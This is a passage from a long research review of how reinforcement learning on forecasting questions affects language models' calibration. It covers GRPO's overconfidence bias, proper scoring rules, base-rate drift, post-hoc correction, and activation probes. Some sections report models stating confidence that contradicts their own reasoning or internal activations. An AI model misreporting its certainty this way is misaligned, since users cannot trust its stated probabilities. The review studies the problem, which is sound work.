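| GRPO | Yes | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO, modified | No | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | No | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
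| PPO | No | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

RLOO compares each rollout with the mean of the others, while PPO trains a second model to estimate the expected reward. All four runs also clipped the updates, a common safeguard that limits how far one batch can move the model, and the three without the division were still well calibrated. The genetics questions differ from news questions in that half of them had the answer Yes, and the model went through them 16 times. But their outcomes were real and noisy, and the same step made the difference between good and poor calibration in both experiments.

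The bias doesn't depend on probabilities or language models. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, gave a simple learning program a choice between an option that always gives a reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise, for an average of −1.1. The program settled on the gamble in all 20 runs with standard GRPO, but chose the safe option without the division.

Yu mainly studies training from comparisons, in which a judge says only which of two attempts went better. This kind of training also favours the gamble, which wins 90% of its comparisons with the safe option and loses 10%, a net of 0.8. A developer who drops the division could therefore bring the same bias back into forecasting by rewarding whichever of two forecasts was closer to the outcome.

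### Extreme forecasts in the Polymarket study

Turtel and colleagues saw the effect on real news questions. When they trained a model with standard GRPO and no safeguards, 39.3% of its forecasts were from 0 to 10% or from 90% to 100%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. They reason, much as in the example above, that lucky overconfidence brings modest gains while the rare losses are heavy, and that the division erases this asymmetry, which the model needs to learn calibration.

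One question asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press conference with Emmanuel Macron that day. The model wrote that Ukraine would definitely come up but that the likelihood of 20 mentions was "astronomically low". It described the probability as almost zero and gave a forecast of 0.000.

With the division removed and still no safeguards, the share of forecasts in the outer tenths fell to 7.9%, but this run produced the garbled responses described earlier. Turtel and colleagues had warned that training without the division is more sensitive to outliers, since a large error produces a large update. They hoped the Brier score would limit the effect of outliers because no single loss can exceed 1.

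They then added safeguards, including the deductions for gibberish and missing explanations, and trained on the larger set of questions. This time 13.1% of forecasts were in the outer tenths, and many that had been close to 0 were clearly above it. Some broken phrases remained. Because the questions and the safeguards changed together, the result doesn't show how much either contributed.

These shares suggest overconfidence but don't measure it directly, because prediction markets list many events that almost certainly won't happen, and a good forecaster should put those below 10%. A model with only 7.9% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90% might be underconfident. The exact zeros and ones are better evidence of overconfidence, because a forecast of 0 is correct only for an impossible event. However, the Brier score barely penalizes rounding a forecast near 0 or 1 to exactly 0 or 1. If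 an event has a true probability of 2%, forecasting 0 instead of 2% adds only 0.0004 to the expected loss.

Despite its extreme forecasts, the model trained with standard GRPO on the 10,000 Polymarket questions did slightly better than the untrained model in a version of the paper with a test of 3,300 questions. Its Brier score was 0.210, compared with 0.214, though the confidence intervals overlap. Modified GRPO, which leaves out the division, scored 0.206. ReMax, which doesn't use the division either, did clearly better at 0.197, and its ECE of 0.051 was 0.046 lower than that of modified GRPO. Calibration therefore depends on more than removing the division, since these two methods both avoid it and still differ considerably.

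### American football and the noise of single results

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) make a broader objection. They argue that rewarding a model for single outcomes fails in practice even with a proper score, for reasons unrelated to the standard deviation. Their 7-billion-parameter model estimated the probability, at any point in an American football game, that the team in possession would win. Football suits this test because the betting market provides a strong independent estimate of the same probability.

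The model's calibration got worse when the researchers used the Brier score against the actual result as the reward. They say one cause is the noise in single outcomes, which pulls the model towards whichever result occurred.

Those pulls should average out over enough independent questions, but football may supply fewer independent results than it seems to, because every play in a game shares the same final result. If a team recovers from a hopeless position, each play on which it looked beaten gets the same surprising label. A large set of plays can therefore reflect the luck of a modest number of games. This could help explain why training on single outcomes failed here but improved calibration in studies whose questions covered thousands of different events.

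The other cause is damage to the model's reasoning. When the model reasoned in words before answering, training on the final probability made its reasoning incoherent. The garbled responses in the Polymarket study may have a similar cause, though Turtel and colleagues attribute them to large, noisy datasets and to rewards that don't separate valid forecasts from invalid ones.

Singh and colleagues changed the reward and the update. They scored each forecast against an empirical win rate instead of the result of the game. The empirical win rate is how often teams in the same situation had won in the past. Using it can make the reward much less noisy. If the true chance of winning is 70%, a single result has a standard deviation of 0.46, while the average of 100 independent results has a standard deviation of 0.046.

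Two versions of the training did not update the model on its reasoning. In one, the model gave its probability without reasoning. In the other, it still reasoned, but a gradient mask excluded the reasoning from the update, so training adjusted the model only through the tokens of the forecast.

With direct prediction, the 7-billion-parameter model was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading general model with no forecasting training. With the mask, the model's forecasts still followed from its reasoning, which ordinary training had corrupted. Neither version needed human labels or worked examples.

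The trained model's Brier score, though, only equalled those of the general model and a tabular estimator, a statistical method that looks up win rates without using a language model. The market did slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information from the game that the other three lacked. It is unsurprising that the trained model did no better than the table, since its reward also came from past win rates. The result shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to state known frequencies accurately. It is less useful for questions such as the ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, for which nobody has hundreds of matching cases to average.

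Noise doesn't always lead to extreme forecasts, either. Levy also blames noise for his failed runs on resolved questions, but in those runs his models settled on 50% for everything. This seems to conflict with the argument about the standard deviation, because he had kept the division, which should push forecasts away from 50%. Perhaps his models couldn't tell likely events from unlikely ones. The p in the formula would then be the base rate of the whole set, and if about half the questions resolved Yes, 2p − 1 would be close to zero and there would be almost no push.

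### Rewards that ignore the stated confidence

A developer can also train on outcomes without scoring the model's confidence, by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Mehul Damani and colleagues, 2025) both argue that such rewards often damage calibration.

*SanSi* (2026) explains how training changes the probabilities a model assigns to a set of options. Suppose the first of two options is right with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. A model that picks the first option 60% of the time earns an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a model that always picks it earns 0.60. Training therefore moves all the probability to the first option, and the model's output no longer shows the 40% chance of being wrong.

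This reward doesn't depend on the numerical confidence the model states beside its answer, so it provides no signal for correcting that number. In the OpenForecaster comparison described earlier, rewarding accuracy alone produced an adapted Brier score below zero, which is worse than the model would have scored by always stating a confidence of zero.

A score below zero takes serious overconfidence. For an answer that is right with probability p, a stated confidence of q has an expected score of

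p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = q(2p − q),

which is negative only if q is more than twice p. A model that is right 20% of the time can claim a confidence of 39% and still score above zero, but at 50% it scores −0.05. The real model's confidence varied from question to question, so its average score doesn't reveal exactly how far it overshot. Still, anyone who wanted to know how likely its answers were to be right would, by this measure, have done better to assume that they were all wrong.

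Chandak and colleagues trained their model without dividing by the standard deviation, so that division can't explain this result. The reward needs to include the model's stated confidence.

*SanSi* applies the same remedy to its options by subtracting the stated probability from the reward. If the model gives option k the probability pₖ and picks it, it earns 1 − pₖ when the option is right and −pₖ when it is wrong. Let dₖ be the true probability that option k is right, and let ∇ stand for the change that a small adjustment of the model's parameters would produce. Since the model picks option k with probability pₖ, the average update follows

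Σ pₖ(dₖ − pₖ)∇log pₖ = Σ (dₖ − pₖ)∇pₖ = −∇ ½Σ(pₖ − dₖ)².

The right-hand side is the direction that most quickly reduces half the squared distance between the stated and true probabilities, so this simple reward has the same effect as a Brier score. In three repeated runs, the model had an ECE of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 after ordinary supervised training on the correct answers. None of the runs used a plain right-or-wrong reward, so the results show that the remedy works but not how much harm it prevents.

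### Whether outcome scoring is to blame

Supporters of outcome training can reply that these are faults of the optimiser or the reward, which a developer can fix while still training on outcomes. This reply is convincing for the division by the standard deviation. In Bereket and Leskovec's toy experiment, training on the same outcomes with the same log score produced an overconfident model with the division and a well-calibrated one without it. If scoring against outcomes were the cause, both models would have been overconfident. Turtel and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues also report better calibration after training without the division.

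The same reply applies to rewarding accuracy alone. That reward depends on outcomes but not on the model's stated confidence, so its failure is an argument for proper scoring rules.

This explanation accounts for only part of the football results. The reasoning is damaged because the update treats every token alike, and the gradient mask prevents that while still allowing reinforcement learning. But the noise comes from the outcomes. No optimiser can recover a 70% chance from one game, and Singh and colleagues got their good results by replacing the game's result with an average over many games. Using more questions would also reduce the noise, as long as the questions don't share outcomes.

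Even with an unbiased algorithm, training needs an especially large number of questions to calibrate forecasts near 0 and 1. If events have a true probability of 99%, there is a 37% chance that all of the first 100 will happen, and nothing in those outcomes would favour a forecast of 0.99 over 1. The first failure may correct the model, but a short training run can end before one occurs, and the two forecasts' Brier scores differ so little that an evaluator may not notice. For events with a true probability of 90%, the chance of seeing no failures falls to 35% after only ten questions.

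Some overconfidence also predates the training. Levy plotted the calibration of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model he had not trained to forecast, and found that events it rated 60% to 70% likely happened only about half the time. A fifth of its forecasts were in that range. A trained model that overstates such probabilities may have done so before training too, so a fair test has to compare the two versions.

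An extreme forecast can also be a reasonable response to bad evidence. One model that Levy trained on market prices instead of outcomes gave a 100% chance that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would be broken by July 11, 2025, when the market probability was 0.6%. The news summary in its prompt included a false statement that violations had already settled the question as Yes, and changing the score or the optimiser would not have corrected that statement.

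Developers may not apply the fix even though it exists. The division is part of the original GRPO, so anyone who reuses the algorithm from mathematics unchanged will also get the bias. Levy ran all his experiments before he had heard of Bereket and Leskovec's result, and some of them before it was published.

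## How much of the gain is a shift towards the base rate

Most questions drawn from the news resolve No. A model whose forecasts start out too high on average can therefore improve its Brier score and ECE by lowering them all, without getting better at predicting which events will happen. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding a model only for outcomes may encourage this kind of forecasting in some set-ups.

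Lowering forecasts improves calibration if the model used to overestimate, and a good forecaster considers how often similar events happen. But the share of Yes outcomes also depends on who wrote the questions. If most training questions resolved No, the model may learn to give low numbers and may do so even when a user asks whether ceasefire talks will fail and they probably will.

### What a lower average is worth

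Suppose a model forecasts 60% for half of its questions and 20% for the other half, while the events happen 45% and 12% of the time, respectively. The average forecast is 40%, but only 28.5% of the events happen. The model's Brier score is 0.191 and its ECE is 0.115.

Now subtract 0.115 from every forecast. The model says 0.485 and 0.085, its Brier score falls to 0.178 and its ECE falls to 0.035. It ranks the questions exactly as before, so its AUROC hasn't changed. In general, if forecasts are too high by g on average, subtracting g from all of them lowers the mean Brier score by g²:

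mean of (q − g − y)² = mean of (q − y)² − 2g × mean of (q − y) + g²

= mean of (q − y)² − g²,

because the mean of q − y is g. The same subtraction does harm elsewhere. On a set of questions where the model's average forecast was already right, taking off 0.115 would raise the Brier score by 0.013.

### Five scoring rules on the same questions

The ceasefire study provides the most detailed evidence on how much of a real gain is a shift towards the base rate. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on the same 7,076 questions with each of five proper scoring rules, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. Each run made 200 updates of 32 questions each, which is slightly less than one pass through the training set. 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the 965 test questions resolved Yes.

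The five rules correct errors with different strength at different points on the scale. Let p be the true probability and q the stated one. If the model raises q slightly, its expected log score changes at the rate

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / [q(1 − q)],

while its expected Brier reward changes at the rate 2(p − q). Both push q towards p, but the log score pushes harder near 0 and 1. The other rules also multiply p − q by some weight that depends on q. For the spherical score, the weight is moderately larger in the middle of the scale. The remaining two come from a family of rules whose weight follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, with a peak at 0.125, and Beta(8,8) puts nearly all of it around 0.5.

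The second column of the table is calculated from the formulas. It gives the ratio of the push against an error at 0.1 to the push against an equally large error at 0.5. The other columns give the test results, pooled over five responses to each question.

| Scoring rule | Push at 0.1 relative to 0.5 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 0.1099 | 0.1861 | 0.7248 |
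| Log | 2.8 | 0.0434 | 0.1653 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | 1 | 0.0568 | 0.1648 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | 0.5 | 0.0538 | 0.1680 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) | 12 | 0.0449 | 0.1677 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0008 | 0.0954 | 0.1731 | 0.7366 |

Four of the five rules cut ECE by about half or more, but AUROC rose by less than 0.03 under every rule. A single AUROC on a test of this size has a standard error of about 0.02. Comparing models on the same questions removes some of that error, but the improvement in ranking is still much less certain than the improvement in calibration.

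Beta(8,8) did little for calibration, probably because it hardly corrects low forecasts. Its push is more than a thousand times weaker at 0.1 than at 0.5, so the model gains almost nothing by saying 0.05 instead of 0.15, and many events on this test belong in that range. The table can't confirm this explanation because it has only one run for each scoring rule. Turtel and colleagues also used the same training settings throughout, which may have suited some rules better than others. The trained models' average response length also varied, from 363 tokens with the spherical score to 2,692 with Beta(8,8).

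Turtel and colleagues plotted the distribution of each model's forecasts, and all the trained models gave many more low forecasts than the untrained one. The gap between a model's average forecast and the share of Yes outcomes, which was 28.5%, also can't be larger than the model's ECE. The log-trained model's average must therefore lie within 4.3 percentage points of that share, while the untrained model's could have been up to 11 points away.

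To see how much depended on chance, they repeated the training three times with the log score and three times with the Brier score, changing only the random seed. The log-trained models had ECEs of 0.034, 0.031 and 0.063, and the Brier-trained models 0.073, 0.059 and 0.065. The log score gave better calibration on average (0.043 against 0.066), though its worst run was worse than the best Brier run. Average AUROC was 0.7395 for both, so the Brier-trained model's better ranking in the main comparison was probably due to chance. Choosing between these two common rules matters less than avoiding a rule like Beta(8,8), at least for a model with this many low-probability questions to answer.

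### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Tetlock and two colleagues had earlier developed a method for dividing differences in Brier score into bias, information and noise, and the study applies it to the trained models. Bias means that the forecasts are too high or too low on average. Information is how closely they track the outcomes, and noise is variation unrelated to the outcomes, such as a model giving different numbers when asked the same question twice.

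The next table shows how much each part contributed to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score. A negative figure means the part got worse.

| Scoring rule | Bias | Information | Noise | Bias as a share of the net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 | 61% |
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 | 58% |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 | 78% |
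| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 | 75% |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 | 64% |

With every rule, more than half of the estimated gain comes from correcting the average level. For the log-trained model, the best calibrated of the five, better information accounts for only about an eighth of the gain. The Brier-trained model gained nearly three times as much information.

These are estimates from a statistical model that doesn't fit the forecasts perfectly. The three parts for the Brier-trained model add up to 9.9% of the untrained score, while the measured improvement was 11.4%. Bias makes up 54% of the Brier-trained model's gain with a single forecast per question and 51% with the median of five, so "about half" is safer than any exact share.

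In the repeated runs, too, Brier-trained models had more information than log-trained ones, by 2.46% of the score, but were also noisier, by 2.28%. This explains how their average AUROC could be identical, since better information improves the ranking and noise worsens it. Someone who can ask the model several times and combine the answers might prefer the Brier-trained version, because combining them removes much of the noise and keeps the information.

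### Comparison with a constant forecast

A model that had learned only the base rate would answer 28.5% to every test question, giving it a Brier score of 0.204 (0.285 × 0.715) and an AUROC of 0.5. The untrained model already had a better Brier score, 0.186, and the log-trained and Brier-trained models reached 0.165. So training did not make the model give the base rate for every question, and it did not damage the model's ability to rank events.

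A partial drift is harder to exclude, because a model can lower all its forecasts and keep its ranking. The ECE gives a rough idea of how much this kind of correction could improve the Brier score. Adjusting the untrained model's forecasts by the average error in each bin would, by the formula above, lower the Brier score by the average of the squared gaps. This reduction is at least the square of the ECE, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. With an ECE of 0.1099, it is at least 0.0121, which is 57% of the reduction from training with the Brier score and close to the share due to bias under the other method.

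The adjusted untrained model would score 0.174 or better, compared with 0.165 for the trained model. The adjustment uses the test answers themselves, so a correction fitted to other questions would improve the score somewhat less.

Asking the untrained model more than once closes much of the remaining gap. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of five answers, its AUROC rose to 0.7415, about the same as the trained models' average for single answers in the repeated runs. Its ECE stayed at 0.107, so its probabilities were still miscalibrated. Correcting the calibration error in each bin as well would bring its Brier score to 0.167 or lower.

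However, the trained models also improve when they answer five times. The Brier-trained model then had a Brier score of 0.161 and an AUROC of 0.771. Training seems to have added some ability to tell events apart that neither repeated sampling nor correcting the overall level of the forecasts can provide, though this ability accounts for the smaller part of the gain. Part of the *AlphaBet* model's gain may also come from better default forecasts, since it improved even without articles to read.

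Comparing a model with a constant forecast can also show that its improvement is mostly an adjustment to the base rate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a model that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation to state, at each step, the probability that it would complete the task. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Training lowered average stated confidence from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the version of the reward, and ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. The Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but always answering 5.7% would also score 0.054.

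Hathidara therefore attributes much of the drop to "the agent learning the base rate" and looks to the rankings for evidence of better judgment. Over the first three steps of an attempt, AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, depending on the reward. The agent had become better at recognizing from the start which tasks it would fail, but it had not measurably improved at telling successful and failed attempts at the same task apart.

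### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

If much of the gain is a matter of level, correcting an untrained model's answers afterwards might supply it more cheaply. Platt scaling does this with two numbers, a and b:

logit(corrected forecast) = a × logit(stated forecast) + b,

where logit(q) is the logarithm of q/(1 − q). The number b moves all forecasts up or down, and a spreads them out or draws them together. A developer chooses both to fit the outcomes of past forecasts. Isotonic regression is a more flexible method that fits a series of steps instead of a smooth curve. Neither method can put a low-ranked event above a high-ranked one, so they improve calibration but have almost no effect on AUROC.

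In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) made the most directly relevant comparison. They tested two models trained on outcomes (the one from *Future-as-Label* and OpenForecaster8B), and the models these started from, before that training, on 1,614 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. They fitted the corrections on 1,917 earlier questions from the same two sites. The "corrected" columns show the results with isotonic regression.

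| | Untrained | Untrained, corrected | Trained | Trained, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B and *Future-as-Label*: Brier score | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.134 |
| ECE | 0.111 | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| AUROC | 0.661 | 0.662 | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-8B and OpenForecaster8B: Brier score | 0.185 | 0.141 | 0.157 | 0.139 |
| ECE | 0.164 | 0.054 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
| AUROC | 0.633 | 0.638 | 0.663 | 0.665 |

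Without correction, training improved the Brier score by 0.021 for the larger model and 0.028 for the smaller one. When the trained and untrained versions are both corrected, the advantage shrinks to 0.003 and 0.002. A simple formula could therefore have supplied about nine-tenths of the gain. The gain in AUROC remains after correction, but it improves the Brier score only slightly because 83% of the questions on this test resolved No. A constant forecast of 17% would score about 0.141, roughly the same as the corrected 8-billion-parameter model and better than OpenForecaster8B without correction.

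The comparison probably understates what training can do. Both trained models had learned to forecast from news articles, but Dai and colleagues gave them only the question, its resolution criteria and the dates, so they could make little use of any skill they had gained at reading evidence. The corrections also had an advantage, because they were fitted to questions from the same sites just before the test period.

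Their paper is mainly about a more elaborate correction called the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. It is a small language model with 1 billion parameters that takes the question and another model's forecast and returns a range of plausible probabilities, described by a mixture of beta distributions. The mean of that mixture is the corrected forecast. The researchers trained the calibrator on outcomes with the log score, and also trained it to match the spread of human forecasts on each question.

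The calibrator reads the question, so it can lower some forecasts more than others and improve the ranking. On the untrained Qwen3-32B's forecasts, it gave a Brier score of 0.133 and an AUROC of 0.686, slightly better than the *Future-as-Label* model. When the researchers withheld Qwen3-32B's forecasts, the calibrator still reached an AUROC of 0.650, close to Qwen3-32B's own 0.661. Much of the ranking on this test seems to come from recognizing which kinds of questions tend to resolve Yes, which even a very small model can learn from their wording and topic.

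All these methods learned their levels from particular sets of questions, so Dai and colleagues also tested them on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market.

| | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.238 | 0.097 | 0.651 |
| with isotonic regression | 0.244 | 0.141 | 0.651 |
| with the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.228 | 0.059 | 0.658 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.638 |
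| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.258 | 0.116 | 0.609 |
| with isotonic regression | 0.258 | 0.152 | 0.608 |
| with the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.235 | 0.061 | 0.620 |
| OpenForecaster8B | 0.244 | 0.093 | 0.632 |

The *Future-as-Label* model had worse calibration and a worse Brier score on Kalshi than the model it started from. Isotonic regression also made calibration worse for both untrained models. One would expect this if the trained model and the regression had both learned a probability level suited to questions that mostly resolve No, and Kalshi had more Yes outcomes.

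Dai and colleagues don't report what share of the Kalshi questions resolved Yes, but we can make a rough guess from their accuracy figures. On the main test, Platt-scaled forecasts were on the correct side of 0.5 about 83% of the time, as they would be if nearly all of them were below 0.5. On Kalshi, they were correct about 60% of the time. If nearly all of them were still below 0.5, around 40% of the Kalshi questions resolved Yes.

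OpenForecaster8B is evidence against a general drift, because it beat its untrained version on all three measures on the same questions. Most of its training questions asked for a name or a place, so they did not have a Yes or No answer for it to favour. Subject matter may also explain some of the failures, since more than half of the Kalshi questions were about finance. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator improved calibration on Kalshi even though its training questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket, so a method that learns from one collection can still do well on another if it takes each question's wording into account.

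Simple corrections fail in other ways too. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried Platt scaling with a fixed a of √3 and no shift, on the theory that language models keep their forecasts too close to 0.5. The Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions but underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. No single choice of a and shift can correct both errors, so the paper adds a separate shift for each source of questions. This method requires resolved questions from every source the model will face, and a reader's question may not come from any of those sources.

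### Tests that could settle the question

One useful test would use questions with a different share of Yes outcomes, which would have to come from other kinds of events or other ways of asking about them. Discarding No questions from the ceasefire study's test set until half of the rest resolved Yes would distort the results. Among events with a true probability of 0.30, about 52% of those left would have happened, so a forecast of 0.30 would look too low even though it was correct.

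The closest existing experiment is in biology. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models up to 16 experimental results and asked how likely a further experiment was to support a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers a gene's activity in a certain type of cell. They chose the hypotheses so that exactly half were true. Before training, the models' probabilities were too low on average. After training with proper scoring rules, Qwen3-30B-A3B's average rose to about 50%.

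Training on news questions lowered the average forecast and training on these balanced questions raised it, so in both cases the model seems to have learned the base rate of its training set. The balanced design contributed to the low starting point, since an untrained model could not have known that half the hypotheses would be true. When Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50%, calibration improved modestly, but discrimination got worse.

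They also applied Platt scaling to the untrained model, a control that most news-forecasting studies lack. This brought its calibration close to that of the trained versions but could not match their discrimination. The trained version with the best ranking, which used ordinary supervised training with the log score instead of reinforcement learning, had an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.752 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.737 for GPT-5.6 Sol. So training with a proper score can teach a model to weigh evidence better, at least when it has 96,000 examples with the same structure. Training also needs many more known outcomes than correction does, which undercuts Igoe and colleagues' argument that correction can't replace training because it needs known outcomes.

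A model that has only learned how confident to be on average can seem honest about its uncertainty in general. The researchers also trained the supervised version on two of their three areas of biology and tested it on the third. Calibration carried over to the new area, but discrimination did not. Exactly half of the hypotheses in each area were true, which the researchers acknowledge may be why calibration carried over.

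Asking each question in negated form would also help, and it needs no new events. Suppose that before training a model gives a 30% chance that Russia and Ukraine will sign a ceasefire and a 70% chance that they will not. If training only taught it to subtract 11 points, it would now give 19% and 59%, which add up to 78%. If it learned instead that ceasefires are rarer than its earlier forecasts implied, it would give 19% and 81%. An ordinary test, which asks only whether each event will happen, would not distinguish the two cases because the answer in both is 19%.

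Only one of the outcome-training studies seems to have published a check of this kind. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and OpenForecaster8B ten consistency tests from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). After training, violations fell by 33% on one measure and 17% on the other when a question was reworded without changing its meaning, but they rose for a question and its negation. A learned lean towards low numbers would produce this pattern, but so would a lean towards high ones, and the published scores don't show whether the pairs added up to less than 1 or more. Spreading forecasts out can also make them less consistent. The fixed correction in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* didn't shift forecasts in either direction, but it increased the squared error on negated pairs by 61%.

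Developers could apply the same idea during training by negating a random half of the questions and reversing their outcomes. Half of all questions would then resolve Yes, whatever the base rate of the original events, so a model could no longer improve its score just by giving lower probabilities. It could still learn that most of the events people ask about don't happen, but it would have to use each question's wording to determine which answer that favours. No published news-forecasting run appears to have used this method, or to have compared one trained model with a corrected version of the untrained model on all three tests.

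## Whether the words and the model's inner state agree with the number

The Polymarket model that wrote "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1" was trained with standard GRPO and no safeguards. Its reward depended only on the final number, so training did not discourage the contradiction between the words and the number. In later runs by Turtel and colleagues, the reward could also include a bonus for a good explanation, but none of their checks compared the doubts in the explanation with the forecast.

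When a forecast's words and number disagree, the reader has to decide which to believe. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also examine its activations, the values it computes internally as it processes text. If the activations predict mistakes better than the stated number does, the model has information about its reliability that training has not taught it to state.

### A probe for a forecasting model

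A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues built probes for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis made by training Qwen3-8B to forecast, using the OpenForecaster questions. The researchers work at Eternis and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Goodfire's AI agents ran the experiments under human review.

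For each training question, they took one rollout, used a language model to judge whether its answer was correct, and trained the probe to predict that judgment. Their main probe reads one of the model's 36 layers late in the response. It reduces each token's activations to two short lists of numbers, multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and averages the products over all tokens. A weighted sum of those averages gives the probability that the answer is correct.

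On 302 test questions with ten rollouts each, the model's stated confidence was roughly right below 0.5 and too high above it. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were right only 44% of the time. The table compares the stated confidence with the probe, and includes two GLM models that the researchers probed but did not train on forecasting.

| Model and questions | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
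|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, main test | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Sky Sports | 0.089 | 0.064 | | |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Al Jazeera | 0.178 | 0.140 | 0.59 | |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model's overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". I think the evidence for the forecasting model is weaker than this conclusion suggests.

 

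The two signals have the same AUROC, so the probe was no better than the stated number at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its only advantage was in the level of its probabilities. Isotonic regression could also map 0.93 to 0.70 and 0.75 to 0.44, using only the model's past forecasts. The researchers compared the probe with a corrected stated number on mathematics but not on forecasts. In the mathematics test, which used a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state its confidence, the corrected number had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

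Calibration also depended on the probe's design. Another type of probe, which gives some tokens more weight than others, ranked answers well but remained overconfident. Both types took their input from the same model, so good calibration comes at least partly from the probe and its training on known outcomes.

The probe may be detecting something other than doubt, such as whether the articles in the prompt contain the answer. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when they did, and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. If about a tenth of the prompts contain the answer, a classifier that recognized only those prompts would have an AUROC of about 0.62. Probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already reached about 0.76.

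The size of the gain is uncertain too. The researchers tried three types of probe on every layer at seven points in the response, a total of 756 combinations, and seem to have chosen the best one by its results on the test questions. On the other news sources, the probe's ECE was only 28% and 21% lower than the stated confidence's, compared with 53% lower on the main test. On Al Jazeera questions, the probe's ECE was 0.140, which is poor.

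### Whether forecasting training causes the gap

The paper does not give the reward that Eternis used, so the overconfidence can't be attributed to a proper scoring rule. According to the prompt, the model scores −(1 − p)² for a correct answer and −1 − p² for a wrong one, where p is its stated confidence. This is the adapted Brier rule minus 1, which is proper, but the reward used in training may have been different. Sarfati and colleagues call the training "RLVR-style", which usually means rewarding only correct answers. They also suggest rewards for calibration as a next step, which would be odd if Eternis had already used one.

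The GLM results show that a gap between a model's stated confidence and its activations can exist without forecasting training. In both models, stated confidence was far worse calibrated than in Eternis-Forecaster 8B and ranked answers less well than the probe. One would expect this pattern if forecasting training taught a model to use information already in its activations when stating its confidence. But the probe's ranking advantage is well supported only for GLM-4.5-Air. GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer in the reasoning, where the probe could read it, and without those rollouts the 95% interval for the advantage includes zero.

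Experiments on other tasks gave mixed results. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training cut the Brier score of Llama-3-8B's stated confidence from 0.504 to 0.166, and the trained number appeared to reflect uncertainty spread across the reasoning. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), three training methods made stated confidence more accurate on average (ECE fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14) but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68).

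A model's stated confidence can fail to match its inner state partly because models tend to state the same few numbers. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, examined a model trained on mathematics with a Brier-style reward for its stated confidence. Its average confidence was 0.23, but the median was 0.01, with a smaller cluster around 0.5. Stated confidence that takes so few values can't reflect fine differences in the activations.

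The missing comparison is with the untrained Qwen3-8B on forecasting questions. OpenForecaster8B would be a useful third model because Chandak and colleagues started from the same Qwen3-8B, used the same questions and published their reward. Probing all three models and correcting their stated numbers would show whether training with a known proper score narrows or widens the gap between the stated number and the activations.

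### Confidence with and without reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues tested whether the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B reaches its number through its written reasoning, as readers naturally assume. They closed the model's reasoning section before it had written anything there, forcing it to answer immediately. For each question, they compared ten of these forced answers with ten ordinary ones.

| Questions | Rank correlation of stated confidence | Forced answer matches the usual answer |
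|---|---|---|
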